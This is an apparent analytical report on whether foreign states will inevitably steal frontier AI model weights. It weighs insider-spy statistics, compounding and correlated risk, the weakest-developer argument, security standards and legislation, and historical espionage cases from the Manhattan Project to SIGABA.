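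Even a perfect count might not give the right *p* for an AI company. Many cleared people have nothing that a foreign state especially wants, while an engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights would be an obvious target. AI companies also can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments do. But Herbig's count includes people who passed on any sort of secret, and some whom the authorities stopped before they passed on anything. Stealing a complete weights file is harder than many of those crimes.

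Herbig's data also suggest that the number of spies depends on more than how hard states try to recruit them. Of those who began spying after 1990, about 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter, and family or friends recruited the rest. A state that made frontier weights a top priority could recruit more actively, but it might also wait for a volunteer.

Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, found many more cases by counting people of any nationality who spied on American soil, including on companies. He identified 1,485 spies between 1990 and 2019. Each year, about one in 13.1 million people born in the United States and one in 2.2 million people born abroad were spies by his count. These rates cover the whole population, most of whom have no valuable secrets to steal, so they don't estimate *p* for insiders. Many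 of the cases also involved illegal arms exports rather than theft of information. Companies were the victims in 16.3% of cases, or about eight a year, but nobody knows how many employees had access to what those spies wanted.

The table shows what different values of *p* would mean for a developer.

| Yearly chance per person | 2,000 people, one year | 2,000 people, five years | 50 people, five years |
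|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 million (known spies with clearances) | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 4 in a million (Grimes's lowest rate) | 0.8% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 30,000 (100 times the known spies) | 6% | 28% | 0.8% |
| 245 in a million (Grimes's highest rate) | 39% | 91% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 (invented) | 86% | Over 99.9% | 22% |

For a company with 2,000 insiders, the chance of a theft over five years could have almost any value, depending on which row is closest to the truth. With 50 insiders, theft by an insider is unlikely in every row. So even a developer that doesn't know *p* can conclude from the formula that it should let very few people copy the weights.

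Estimates for other kinds of attack are no more reliable. RAND's feasibility scores for its 38 methods are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the 32 experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and only two specialized in insider threats. Putting these scores into the formula gives a result that looks more precise than such rough estimates justify.

### People and copies are not independent

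The formula also requires each person or site to succeed or fail independently. They don't, so the result can be too high or too low.

Suppose ten sites each have a 2% yearly risk, but the whole 2% comes from one possible flaw in software that they all use. Either a thief finds the flaw and can rob every site, or nobody finds it and they all stay safe. The yearly chance of losing the weights is then 2%, the same as for one site, not the 18% that the formula gives.

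Someone who estimates the risk by inspecting each site separately may overlook a flaw that all the sites share. Suppose each of ten sites has a 2% yearly risk from its own staff and buildings, and there is also a 10% yearly chance that a thief finds a flaw in the software they all use. The total yearly risk is then about 26%, compared with about 18% from the staff and buildings alone. Closing nine of the sites would still leave a risk of about 12%, because the last site would still run the same software.

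The risks from different people are also linked. Velazquez met Ana Montes while they were students and recruited her for Cuba. Montes became the top official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the US military, and spied for 17 years. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began spying, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access to classified information. One spy in a company therefore makes a second more likely. Employees also go through the same vetting, so a weakness in it could let in several spies.

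But shared controls can reduce the risk from everyone at once. Suppose Anthropic's second-approval rule means that a thief needs two corrupt insiders, and that any two in the same year would find each other and cooperate. With 50 people at 0.1% each, the yearly risk falls from 5% to about 0.1%. With 2,000 people, it falls only from 86% to 59%, because at least two would probably be corrupt. These figures assume that people become corrupt independently. The rule would be less effective against a spy like Velazquez, who recruits colleagues, or if a colleague approved requests carelessly.

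### The yearly risk changes

Using the same *r* every year assumes that the risk of theft next year is the same however many years have passed. Grimes calls this kind of risk "memoryless" in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The assumption might be reasonable for radioactive atoms, but the risk of theft can change as security teams learn from attacks and attackers develop better methods.

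If the risk changes from year to year, we multiply each year's chance of no theft to get the chance of no theft over the whole period. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year as defences improve. The chance of a theft within five years is then 34%, compared with 67% if the risk stayed at 20%. Over unlimited time, it rises only to about 35%, because the yearly risk shrinks so quickly. So a developer can face some risk every year forever and still probably never lose its weights.

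The risk could also rise. If it starts at 5% and grows by half each year, the chance of a theft within five years is 52%, compared with 23% at a constant 5%. A rising risk may be closer to the present situation, since Anthropic reportedly expects AI to help attackers faster than defences mature. The risk might also rise for a few years and then fall if the work on SL5 succeeds, and a single year's figure isn't enough to predict which path it will take.

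### Not knowing the risk makes survival more likely

Suppose we know that the risk of theft is exactly 10% a year. The chance that nobody steals the weights in ten years is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Now suppose we don't know the risk, and it is equally likely to be 0% a year, perhaps because the defences are excellent, or 20%, because they have a serious hole. The average is still 10%. At 0%, the weights are certain to survive for ten years, and at 20%, they have about an 11% chance. The overall chance of survival is halfway between, at about 55%.

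The chance of surviving the first year is 90% in both cases. They diverge later because the longer weights survive, the more likely they are to belong to a company whose defences work. If we knew that the weights had survived for ten years, we should be about 90% confident that the risk was 0% all along.

The result doesn't depend on a risk of exactly zero, which is unrealistic. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the weights still have a 51% chance of not being stolen within ten years. So someone who is unsure about the yearly risk and simply compounds the average of their guesses will overestimate the chance of theft.

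A developer whose risk really is 20% a year has an 89% chance of losing its weights within ten years, and it may not know that its risk is that high. It would learn less from a decade without a detected theft than the example suggests, since a careful thief would leave no sign. Having skilled testers attack its systems would be more informative.

### Certain eventually, but not necessarily soon

If the yearly risk of theft never falls below some fixed level above zero, the chance of a theft approaches 100% over time, but this can be slow. At 1% a year, a theft becomes more likely than not after 69 years and 90% likely after 229 years. At 10% a year, it becomes 90% likely after about 22 years.

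A particular model is worth stealing for much less time than that, because better ones replace it. If a model matters for three years, a 1% yearly risk of theft gives a 3% chance of losing it in that time, and a 10% yearly risk gives 27%. For theft to be 90% likely within three years, the yearly risk would have to be about 54%. Showing that the risk is that high requires evidence about the company's defences and the state's efforts, not just the observation that small risks add up.

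The argument works better for a developer's whole series of models, or for several developers together, because the risk keeps adding up over years or across companies even as individual models become obsolete. If the chance of theft by a state is a constant 10% a year, a developer that always has a frontier model has a 65% chance of losing at least one within ten years. But it still has a good chance of keeping any particular model secret for as long as that model matters.

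## Whether one poorly defended developer is enough

A state that wants a frontier model may not care which company made it. This allows a shorter argument for inevitable theft, one that makes no claim about how good the best defences could be:

1. The state needs a frontier model from somewhere.
2. Several developers have models near the frontier.
3. Some of them are less secure than others.
4. So the state can rob the least secure one, however well the others defend themselves.

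This is an argument for the at-least-one claim. Someone could accept it and still believe that a careful developer can keep its own weights.

### Six developers, one of them weak

Suppose there are six frontier developers, and that over some period a state has a 40% chance of stealing the weights of the least secure one and a 5% chance with each of the other five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all six avoid theft is 0.6 × 0.95⁵, or about 46%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 54%. The table shows how this chance changes when different companies improve their security.

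| Change | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| The best-defended company cuts its risk from 5% to 1% | 52% |
| All five well-defended companies cut their risk to zero | 40% |
| The weakest company cuts its risk from 40% to 10% | 30% |
| The weakest company cuts its risk from 40% to 5% | 26% |

Cutting the weakest company's risk of theft from 40% to 5% multiplies the chance that no company loses its weights by 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6. Cutting the best-defended company's risk from 5% to 1% multiplies that chance by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

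The attempts would not be independent, because developers use the same chips and cloud companies. But this can't change the 54% much, because the chance of at least one loss must be between 40%, the weakest developer's own risk, and 65%, the sum of all six risks.

The example also assumes that the state attacks all six companies. RAND thinks that even the top cyber powers mount only a handful of top-priority operations a year, and AI companies are not their only targets. A state that can make only one attempt, and knows which company is weakest, has a 40% chance of success. If that company improves its defenses so that an attack on it has a 5% chance of success, the state's best chance against any of the six falls to 5%. That cuts the risk from this state by seven-eighths, while the same improvement only roughly halves the risk from a state that attacks all six.

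A well-defended developer still has a reason to spend more on security. Going from 5% to 1% barely changes the 54%, but it removes four-fifths of the risk to the developer's own model. How much that matters to anyone else depends on whether the state could get an equally good model elsewhere.

### How close the developers are

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines models' test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and the median time in the lead has been about seven weeks.

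These figures count models rather than companies, so they overstate how often one company overtakes another. For example, one OpenAI model, o1, replaced another, o1-mini, at the top.

Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows more clearly how far apart the companies are. On 31 March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead with 144.6 points, two points ahead of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's o3 passed it 16 days later with 147.1. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so Google's two-point lead equaled about seven weeks of progress. But the margins of error for Gemini and o1 overlap, so Google may not have been ahead.

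That is good evidence that the top two or three companies are close, but weak evidence about the fifth or sixth. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first, then Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and Google. On that ranking, only four foreign companies had released a better general model than any Chinese company had. The number could change with the next few releases, but a Chinese spy agency seems to have fewer useful targets than there are well-known AI companies.

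### How much their security differs

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few very advanced ones might be starting on SL4, while some were still at a much lower level. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because companies do not publish such ratings, and she did not name the weak ones. She said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer.

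The Financial Times's sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at about the same security level in December 2026. Published accounts of that article give no ratings for Meta, SpaceXAI or Google. Security is plausibly uneven across companies, but nobody outside the industry can say which is weakest or by how much. Spies may be able to find out by probing the companies' defenses.

The companies' published promises don't settle the matter either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety policies of twelve developers, including all five American companies in the September ranking, and lists weight security as a shared element. The developers usually promise to protect weights against more sophisticated thieves as models become more dangerous. But *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, criticises the fact that each company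 decides for itself which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. Two companies could therefore make the same promise and end up with very different defences.

Some promises also depend on what rivals do. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has said it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. This could improve security at good companies, but not at a bad one. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy let it lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A poorly defended developer can therefore give others a reason to spend less on protecting their weights, in addition to losing its own.

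### Copies outside the developer

A developer's weights are only as safe as the least secure place that holds them. A thief who wants Claude's weights can target Anthropic or any cloud company that runs the model in its own data centres, so six developers may mean fifteen or twenty targets.

A cloud company may also hold the weights of several developers. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models with Microsoft, and Microsoft's cloud now also offers Claude. If OpenAI's models and Claude both run in Microsoft's data centres, one intruder there might reach the weights of both. But a developer with poor security could become safer by keeping its weights only with a large cloud company that protects them well.

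Developers have a harder time supervising customers who run a model on their own premises. A contract can forbid these customers to copy the weights but can't prevent them from doing it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a scheme from the company OPAQUE that would let weights run only on approved machines. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, so the scheme remains unproven on actual hardware and against a state.

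A government agency that wants to use a model on a network with no internet connection needs a copy of the weights on that network. The network may be better protected than the developer's, but some of the spies in Herbig's study worked with this kind of secret system.

Government testing does not have to create more copies of a model's weights. In May 2026, SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that every major American frontier developer had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate unreleased models. For most of this work, the models can stay on the developers' machines. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential order set up a further voluntary scheme that lets developers give agencies access up to 30 days before a wider release. Semafor's *View*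 reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details of its evaluation framework. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how the agencies protect what they receive.

### When the weakest company's model is not good enough

One poorly defended developer is enough only if its models are worth stealing. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. A state would therefore gain little general capability by stealing from a developer further behind than that, because it could download a comparable model for free. If we exclude the company with the 40% risk from our example for this reason, the chance of at least one useful theft falls from 54% to 23%.

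The leading company may also be further ahead than its products show. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system it called Model 2, which employees used heavily for coding and other work. It was a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A state that stole a weaker company's weights would not have obtained a comparable model.

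Model 2's lead was probably modest. Anthropic considered the improvement smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year, and told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release. But Anthropic also said that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models, which makes such gaps hard to measure. It also saw signs that its models were speeding up AI research. If a leader's private models help it build better ones faster than its rivals can, the gap between the first-place and fourth-place developers could grow quickly.

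How well the weakest-developer argument works therefore depends on what the state wants the model for. A state that wants help finding software flaws or designing weapons might be satisfied with the fourth-best model in the world, but one trying to win a race to automate AI research wants the leader's private model and has to get past the leader's defences to steal it.

### Is there a minimum standard?

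Requiring every developer to meet the same minimum standard for weight security could directly weaken premise 3. Several detailed proposals existed by early December 2026, but no American law set a specific level of weight security for all frontier developers.

Two of the proposals use RAND's levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for SL3, adapted from a catalogue published by the standards agency NIST. They address 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for a company to introduce within six to twelve months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres that face top-priority state attacks. Both documents are voluntary, as is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which recommends basics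 such as giving each user and program only the access they need.

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The act is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. The European Union's AI Act comes closer by requiring an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models, but it doesn't say which attackers that level has to stop.

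The US defence budget law for 2026, enacted in December 2025, could create a more specific minimum. Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys, which must cover the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems, as the law firm Freshfields notes. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, explains that the department must then build the framework into its contract rules for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Unlike most other measures, this would cover cloud hosts as well as developers, but a developer can avoid it by not selling to the Pentagon. Section 6601 deals specifically with theft by states, but only requires the NSA to write guidance, according to Lawfare.

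The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover the industry more broadly. As introduced in July 2026, the bill applies its main duties to frontier developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. They would have to publish and follow a safety framework that covers the security of their weights, and pay for an independent audit every year. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The bill doesn't set a security level, so the minimum could end up closer to SL2 or to SL4.

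Congress has not passed it. In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a new version that would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

The level of a minimum security standard matters more than whether one exists. SL3 is the easiest level to impose soon, but it is designed to stop criminals and insiders. Suppose every company is at SL3 and a state's top-priority operation has a 40% chance of success against each. Across six companies, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. The 5% risks in the earlier example may be too optimistic, given OpenAI's and Anthropic's security ratings.

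A minimum of SL4 or SL5 would help much more but also cost much more, though American rivals, at least, would all bear the cost. It would also leave few poorly defended developers from which a thief could steal the best models. All four companies that Artificial Analysis ranked above the Chinese developers in September are American, so one country's law could cover them all.

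## What the record of state theft shows

The fifth premise of the argument for inevitable theft is that states have stolen comparable secrets before. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief relies on it. After explaining why China would want unreleased American models, the article asks whether Chinese hackers have the means to steal them, and points to their intrusions at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecommunications companies. Spelled out, the inference runs:

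1. States have stolen valuable secrets from large organisations that wanted to protect them.
2. Weights are like those secrets, and AI companies are like those organisations.
3. Therefore a state that wants the weights will steal them.

The article concludes only that AI companies need the government's help. To establish 3, one would have to show that the past victims defended their secrets about as well as a developer could defend its weights, and that states usually succeeded when they tried to steal them.

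### Six famous thefts

The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union had several spies inside it despite guarded sites, censored mail and strict limits on what each worker knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the plutonium bomb's design to a Soviet courier in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Fuchs had been spying since 1941, when he was still in Britain, but American codebreakers identified him only in 1949, from decrypted Soviet cables. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who gave away the design, never faced charges.

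In Operation Aurora, hackers in China broke into Google and other companies in the second half of 2009. They used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer that let them take over a computer when an employee opened a malicious web page. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that they targeted over two dozen companies. Google noticed the intrusion in December, some months after the campaign began, and announced in January 2010 that it had lost intellectual property.

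In 2014, hackers whom American officials linked to China used a contractor's stolen credentials to log in to the Office of Personnel Management, which handles human resources for the US government. They copied background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including forms in which applicants for security clearances disclose their debts, drug use and foreign friends. The agency expelled a different intruder that May without noticing these hackers. It did not discover the theft until April 2015, about 11 months after they broke in.

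In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that the NSA had developed. Criminals and other states soon used some of them in attacks. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools, although many people suspect Russia. Some of the files dated from 2013, so the thieves may have had them for about three years before the public knew.

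Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into many American agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Customers let the spies in by installing the updates. SolarWinds first traced the break-in to September 2019, according to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, a report by Congress's auditing agency, GAO, notes that the company's chief executive later said it began as early as January 2019. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, between 15 and 23 months after it started. The spies took information on counter-intelligence investigations and sanctions policy, among other things, according to the trade news site ChannelE2E, which cites Reuters.

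In May 2023, a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading the email of senior American officials. It had obtained a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems use to verify a user's identity. The key should have worked only on personal accounts, but a flaw made it work on business and government ones too, so the group could open almost any mailbox on Microsoft's online email service. It read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group got the key.

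### The nearest cases in AI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. OpenAI's executives told staff about the breach that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. They thought the culprit was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government.

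This may therefore not have been a state theft, although outsiders have only the company's word for that. It is another case in which ideas leaked from an AI company but the weights did not. It also shows that a breach can stay out of the public record for more than a year.

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is much better documented. Ding copied more than 500 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of the chips into a supercomputer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen secrets in some detail but does not mention weights.

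Google's defences looked reasonable. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), it monitored some data transfers, checked every device that joined its network, required two-factor authentication and let only employees with a relevant job see these files. Ding pasted the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at the office door to make him appear to be at work.

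Ding started the uploads in May 2022, and Google discovered them 19 months later, on 29 December 2023. Earlier that month, Google had noticed him uploading other files, but he told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google checked his older activity only after a tip about the start-up he was running in Beijing, according to The Wire China.

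Ding's espionage convictions did not stand, although people often cite him as an example of Chinese state espionage. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that the judge later sentenced him to just under a year in prison, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. At trial, his lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents (Bloomberg Government's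 *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which is more worrying than Ding's sentence. If a feeble thief could take Google's secrets for a year without Google noticing, a trained agent in the same job could presumably do at least as well. But Ding stole documents, which are small. Even if each of his 500 files took up a megabyte, a two-terabyte weights file would be 4,000 times as large as all of them together, and too large to paste into a note.

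The most recent case is still only suspected. On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used Artex, an AI hacking tool, to break into several US government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China denied it (The Straits Times, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*). The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyse public information, and investigators have not yet established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive (Gulf News, *US agency breaches raise alarm*).

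According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, Artex repeatedly tries to exploit known flaws that its targets have not yet fixed. The FBI warned in November that some intruders using it had gained high-level access in less than three hours. The report is a reason to expect faster attacks on many more targets, but it is weak evidence of how a state would fare against a company that fixes known flaws promptly and keeps its weights on separate machines.

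### What the public record leaves out

A list of famous thefts will make states look more successful than they are. Successful thefts lead to trials, official inquiries and books, but a spy agency does not announce that it tried to rob a company and failed. The company may not know that it was a target, and if it does, it has little reason to publish the details.

Occasionally someone can count the failed attacks. In September 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate attacks on roughly 30 companies and governments, and Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state was behind them. Because the hackers worked through Claude, Anthropic could see the failed attacks as well as the successful ones. As many as four succeeded, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*, or about 13%. Reports from the victims alone would have left out the failures.

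That 13% is a poor estimate of a state's chance of stealing weights. Anthropic shut the campaign down, so some attacks might have worked given more time, and it did not say who the targets were or how well they were defended. Even if the chance were only 13% per target, a state that attacked ten such targets would have about a 76% chance of getting into at least one.

Undetected thefts bias the record in the other direction, and the way known thefts came to light suggests that many go undetected. Microsoft learned of one breach from a customer, the State Department, whose security team had written its own alert. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway. Microsoft then identified 21 other victims. If the hackers had not targeted the State Department, they might have kept reading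 the other victims' email for much longer.

Other discoveries also depended on luck. FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds operation while investigating a breach of its own systems, someone tipped off Google about Ding, and the Shadow Brokers published what they had.

The two biases can hide almost any success rate. This table compares two invented scenarios in which a state makes 100 attempts on well-defended targets. In the first, the state usually fails, but its victims often find out when it succeeds. In the second, it usually succeeds and is so careful that hardly anyone notices.

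| | State usually fails | State usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Successful thefts out of 100 attempts | 10 | 60 |
| Share of successes that become public | 50% | 4% |
| Share of failures that become public | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of publicly known successes | 5 | 2.4 |
| Average number of publicly known failures | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Success rate among publicly known attempts | 74% | 75% |

Someone who reads only the news would see much the same short list, mostly of successes, in both worlds. They could tell the worlds apart if they knew how many attempts the state had made, but only the state knows that.

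Older cases are a little more informative because archives have opened and people have talked. The public learned about Hall's spying only in the 1990s, about fifty years after it happened. The full record of the 2020s may take as long to appear, and today's models will no longer matter by then.

### Whether the victims were well defended

The strong claim is about the best defence a developer could run, so the most relevant thefts are from targets with defences comparable to SL5. The table shows the known weaknesses of the six famous victims and whether each thief got the most valuable secret or only something near it.

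| Theft | Did the thief get the main prize? | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic espionage | Yes, the design of the bomb | British and American officials trusted Fuchs although he had been a communist in Germany |
| Operation Aurora | Unclear, since Google did not say exactly what it lost | An employee's ordinary computer could be a route to valuable software |
| Office of Personnel Management | Yes, its most sensitive files | A contractor's stolen login was enough to get in |
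| NSA tools | Yes, working tools and the flaws they used | Not publicly known |
| SolarWinds | Probably not, since there is no public sign of access to classified networks | Agencies trusted a supplier's updates |
| Microsoft's signing key | Yes | The key still worked two years after Microsoft had meant to retire it |

In four of the six cases, the thief got the victim's most valuable secret, so the record is not limited to thefts of minor information. But organisations do not always protect their most valuable secrets well, and at least two of these four victims protected theirs badly. A House committee concluded in 2016 that the Office of Personnel Management could have delayed, reduced or perhaps prevented its loss with basic measures that it was already supposed to have taken. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the Microsoft intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred",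 and that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The agencies exposed through SolarWinds were no better prepared. In the month that breach was discovered, GAO reported that none of 23 civilian agencies had fully adopted the basic practices for managing supplier risks.

These verdicts deserve some caution, because an inquiry that starts from a known theft can nearly always find a mistake that made it possible, and the mistake looks more obvious in hindsight. Someone who makes the strong claim could add that every large organisation makes such mistakes, so some theft might be practically certain even if each one is avoidable. But a list of victims leaves out the organisations that made fewer mistakes or caught the intruder in time, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are. Some secrets withstood years of espionage, and the record should include them.

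The cases of the Manhattan Project and the NSA are harder to dismiss, because both belonged to a rich government that put great effort into secrecy and still lost the secrets they most wanted to protect.

The bomb project already had many of the measures that people now propose for AI, including remote sites, vetting and strict limits on who knew what. Those measures failed because several people who needed to know the design chose to give it away. This is about the best historical evidence for the strong claim, but it applies more to an AI company's methods than to its weights. Klaus Fuchs, one of those people, could explain the bomb because he understood it. No researcher can memorize a trillion numbers, so a spy would still have to get a copy of the weights past whatever controls the company had.

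The NSA's losses cast doubt on the hope that government help will solve the problem, because the agency is an obvious source of that help. They also weaken the argument that weights are too large to steal. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking secret material home for about two decades. Prosecutors estimated that he had 50 terabytes of data, enough for 25 copies of a two-terabyte model, though they never showed that he gave any of it to a foreign state. SL5's rules on supervised access and outside devices are meant to stop people like Martin, but the NSA also had strict rules and did not catch him breaking them in all that time.

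Martin's case fits the LessWrong sceptic's prediction about people better than the technical half of the strong claim. It shows that an organisation with great expertise and strong reasons to be careful may still not use supervision and locked-down machines consistently, but it does not show that these measures fail when they are used consistently.

### How far the cases carry over to weights

Weights are harder to steal than most of the secrets in the record because the files are much larger. A limit on outgoing data could make stealing a weights file take weeks or months, but it would not have stopped the theft of a tiny signing key or a collection of hacking tools that can fit on a memory stick. The loss of weights is more permanent, though, because their owner can't cancel them as Microsoft could cancel its key once it knew about the theft.

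The cases are strong evidence for the capability claim. Agencies and companies with large budgets lost some of their most valuable secrets and often didn't find out for a year or more. Some of the states responsible were probably spending far less than the $1 billion RAND budgets for a top-priority operation. A top-tier state that can do this very likely has a realistic way to steal a model from a company that is only a few years old.

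These cases are much weaker evidence for the strong claim. No target is known to have had anything like SL5's isolated network and eight independent layers of security. The two targets that took secrecy most seriously lost mainly knowledge and small files, except for Martin's hoard, which may never have reached a state. The cases give no reason to think a state is about as likely to succeed against a defence like SL5's as against an ordinary company.

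The conditional claim has more support, because AI companies today look more like the victims in these cases than like a finished SL5 system. How much more is uncertain, because RAND made the assessments behind the Financial Times ratings without access to Anthropic's systems, Anthropic said, according to The Straits Times. The company's real security could therefore be better or worse than SL3. But Microsoft is far larger than Anthropic or OpenAI and has practiced responding to intruders since 2009, and one state's hackers still obtained a key that could open almost any mailbox it hosted. Another state's hackers reached its source code in a separate intrusion, which Microsoft first disclosed in January 2024. A developer at about SL3 has little reason to expect better results against the same hackers.

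## Technical secrets that withstood state espionage for years

The historical argument rests on the rule that a determined state always gets the secret it wants. One well-documented failure is enough to disprove it, and the best candidate involves an American cipher machine from the Second World War.

### SIGABA

SIGABA was the US Army's name for a cipher machine that the Navy called the ECM. It scrambled text by sending electric current through a row of wired wheels, or rotors, which turned as the operator typed. Germany's Enigma machine worked on the same principle, but its rotors moved in a regular pattern that codebreakers could exploit. SIGABA used extra rotors to move the main ones in a seemingly random pattern.

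American forces used SIGABA for their most sensitive messages from 1941 until the end of the 1950s. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), a history published by the NSA, gives German and Japanese evidence that neither country could read those messages during the war. A German signals intelligence group noted in its war diary in March 1944 that it had begun to study American messages that almost certainly came from SIGABA. It made no progress, and that September it dropped the work as "unprofitable". Japan's naval attaché in Berlin reported home that the Germans were getting poor results against American communications. After the war, captured German codebreakers spoke proudly about the ciphers they had broken, but none claimed to have broken SIGABA.

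This evidence that the secret held is unusually good because it comes from the people who tried to steal it, but it has gaps. The Americans avoided pressing the German air force's codebreakers about SIGABA, in case their questions gave something away. Mucklow also offers no comparable evidence from the Soviet Union, which had many spies in the American government. The Crypto Museum's *SIGABA* page rightly qualifies its claim that nobody ever broke the machine with "as far as we know".

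Germany gave up after six months even though it was losing a war. Someone who makes the strong claim could reply that Germany therefore wasn't determined, but then "determined" seems to mean little more than "successful".

By the end of the war the Americans had 10,060 SIGABA machines and more than 450,000 rotors, so they were not protecting SIGABA by keeping it rare. Its designers followed the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and that its security should come from a key that is easy to change. Operators changed the arrangement of the rotors every day, and a month's settings fitted on one sheet of paper. By the lowest of Mucklow's estimates, an enemy trying every arrangement would have needed 2⁴⁸·⁴, or about 370 trillion, attempts, which would take almost 12,000 years at a thousand attempts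 a second.

Armed soldiers guarded the machines overseas, and many of the Army's came with an incendiary bomb to destroy them in an emergency. A private company built the body of the machine, but the Army and Navy wired the rotors themselves. They did not let even their British allies see how the machines worked.

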